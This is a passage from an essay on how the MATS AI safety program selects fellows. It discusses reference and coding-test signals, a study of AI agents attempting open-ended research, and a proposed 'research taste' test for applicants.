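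- **Views.** Applicants ranked the risks from AI, and MATS scored how closely their order matched its own, according to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*.
- **References.** A reference from an AI safety organization was the type that best predicted whether mentors would rank an applicant.

There are reasons for all three. A 12-week program has little time to teach someone the field, and mentors want people who care about its goals. But the evidence that the three identify better researchers is weak. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that round 9 fellows with a reference from an AI safety organization had an average rating of 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the rest. Knowing about the reference did not improve predictions of the rating once the analysis took reviewers' scores into account. Newcomers without such a reference have the same problem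 as students who can't afford a certificate, but they can't solve it with money.

### What to test when AI agents do the engineering

A coding test made more sense when a mentor's main need was someone to build and run experiments. AI agents can now do much of that work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on what they still can't do. The study took the main research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resembles the data a model expects. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing power. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

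The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. But the original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled what the authors had tried, but the agents chose their next steps badly. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches and gave up on all of them after small tests, within 14 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that no method of that kind could work, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap". AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts, often for the same reasons the authors did. The agents responded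 by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, that agent failed in similar ways. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (October 2026), agents chose their own questions. AI reviewers judged the papers good enough or borderline for a workshop but rated their novelty and generality low. Developers have released stronger models since Kirgis and colleagues ran their experiments, so any test of what people add will need regular updating.

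For now, selection should put less weight on applicants' ability to build experiments and more on their judgement about which experiments are worth building, which criticisms are fatal and when to start again. MATS has begun to do this with a "research taste" test, which 394 applicants took in 2026. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports that adding the first part of this test to the composite score raised the AUC for predicting mentors' rankings by 0.05, compared with 0.01 for the coding test. The confidence interval for the taste test's gain just touches zero, and the analysis doesn't show whether the mentors' rankings are right.

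The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues suggests a better test. Applicants would receive a flawed paper written by an agent, its data and a long list of objections from AI reviewers. They would then say which objection matters most and what they would do next. Graders could compare their answers with the verdict of someone who had spent months on the same question. Listing the flaws would no longer set anyone apart, because the AI reviewers already found many of them. The agents failed to separate the serious objections from the minor ones.

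MATS mentors could supply such questions from their own unpublished work. Experts may disagree about which flaw is worst, so graders should accept more than one well-argued answer. Applicants would have to take the test under supervision, as OSCP candidates do.

This test may not work better than the coding test did. To find out, MATS could give it to every applicant who reaches mentors, withhold the scores from the mentors, and check whether the scores predict how well fellows do. It could also fill some places by lottery to avoid range restriction. If the true correlation were 0.4, about 47 people drawn at random from the applicants, or 16 a round for three rounds, would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Some mentors would object to taking fellows they had not chosen, and some of those fellows would struggle. An easier first step would be to publish the spread of coding scores among applicants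 and among fellows, so that anyone could calculate how much range restriction had weakened the correlations MATS already has.
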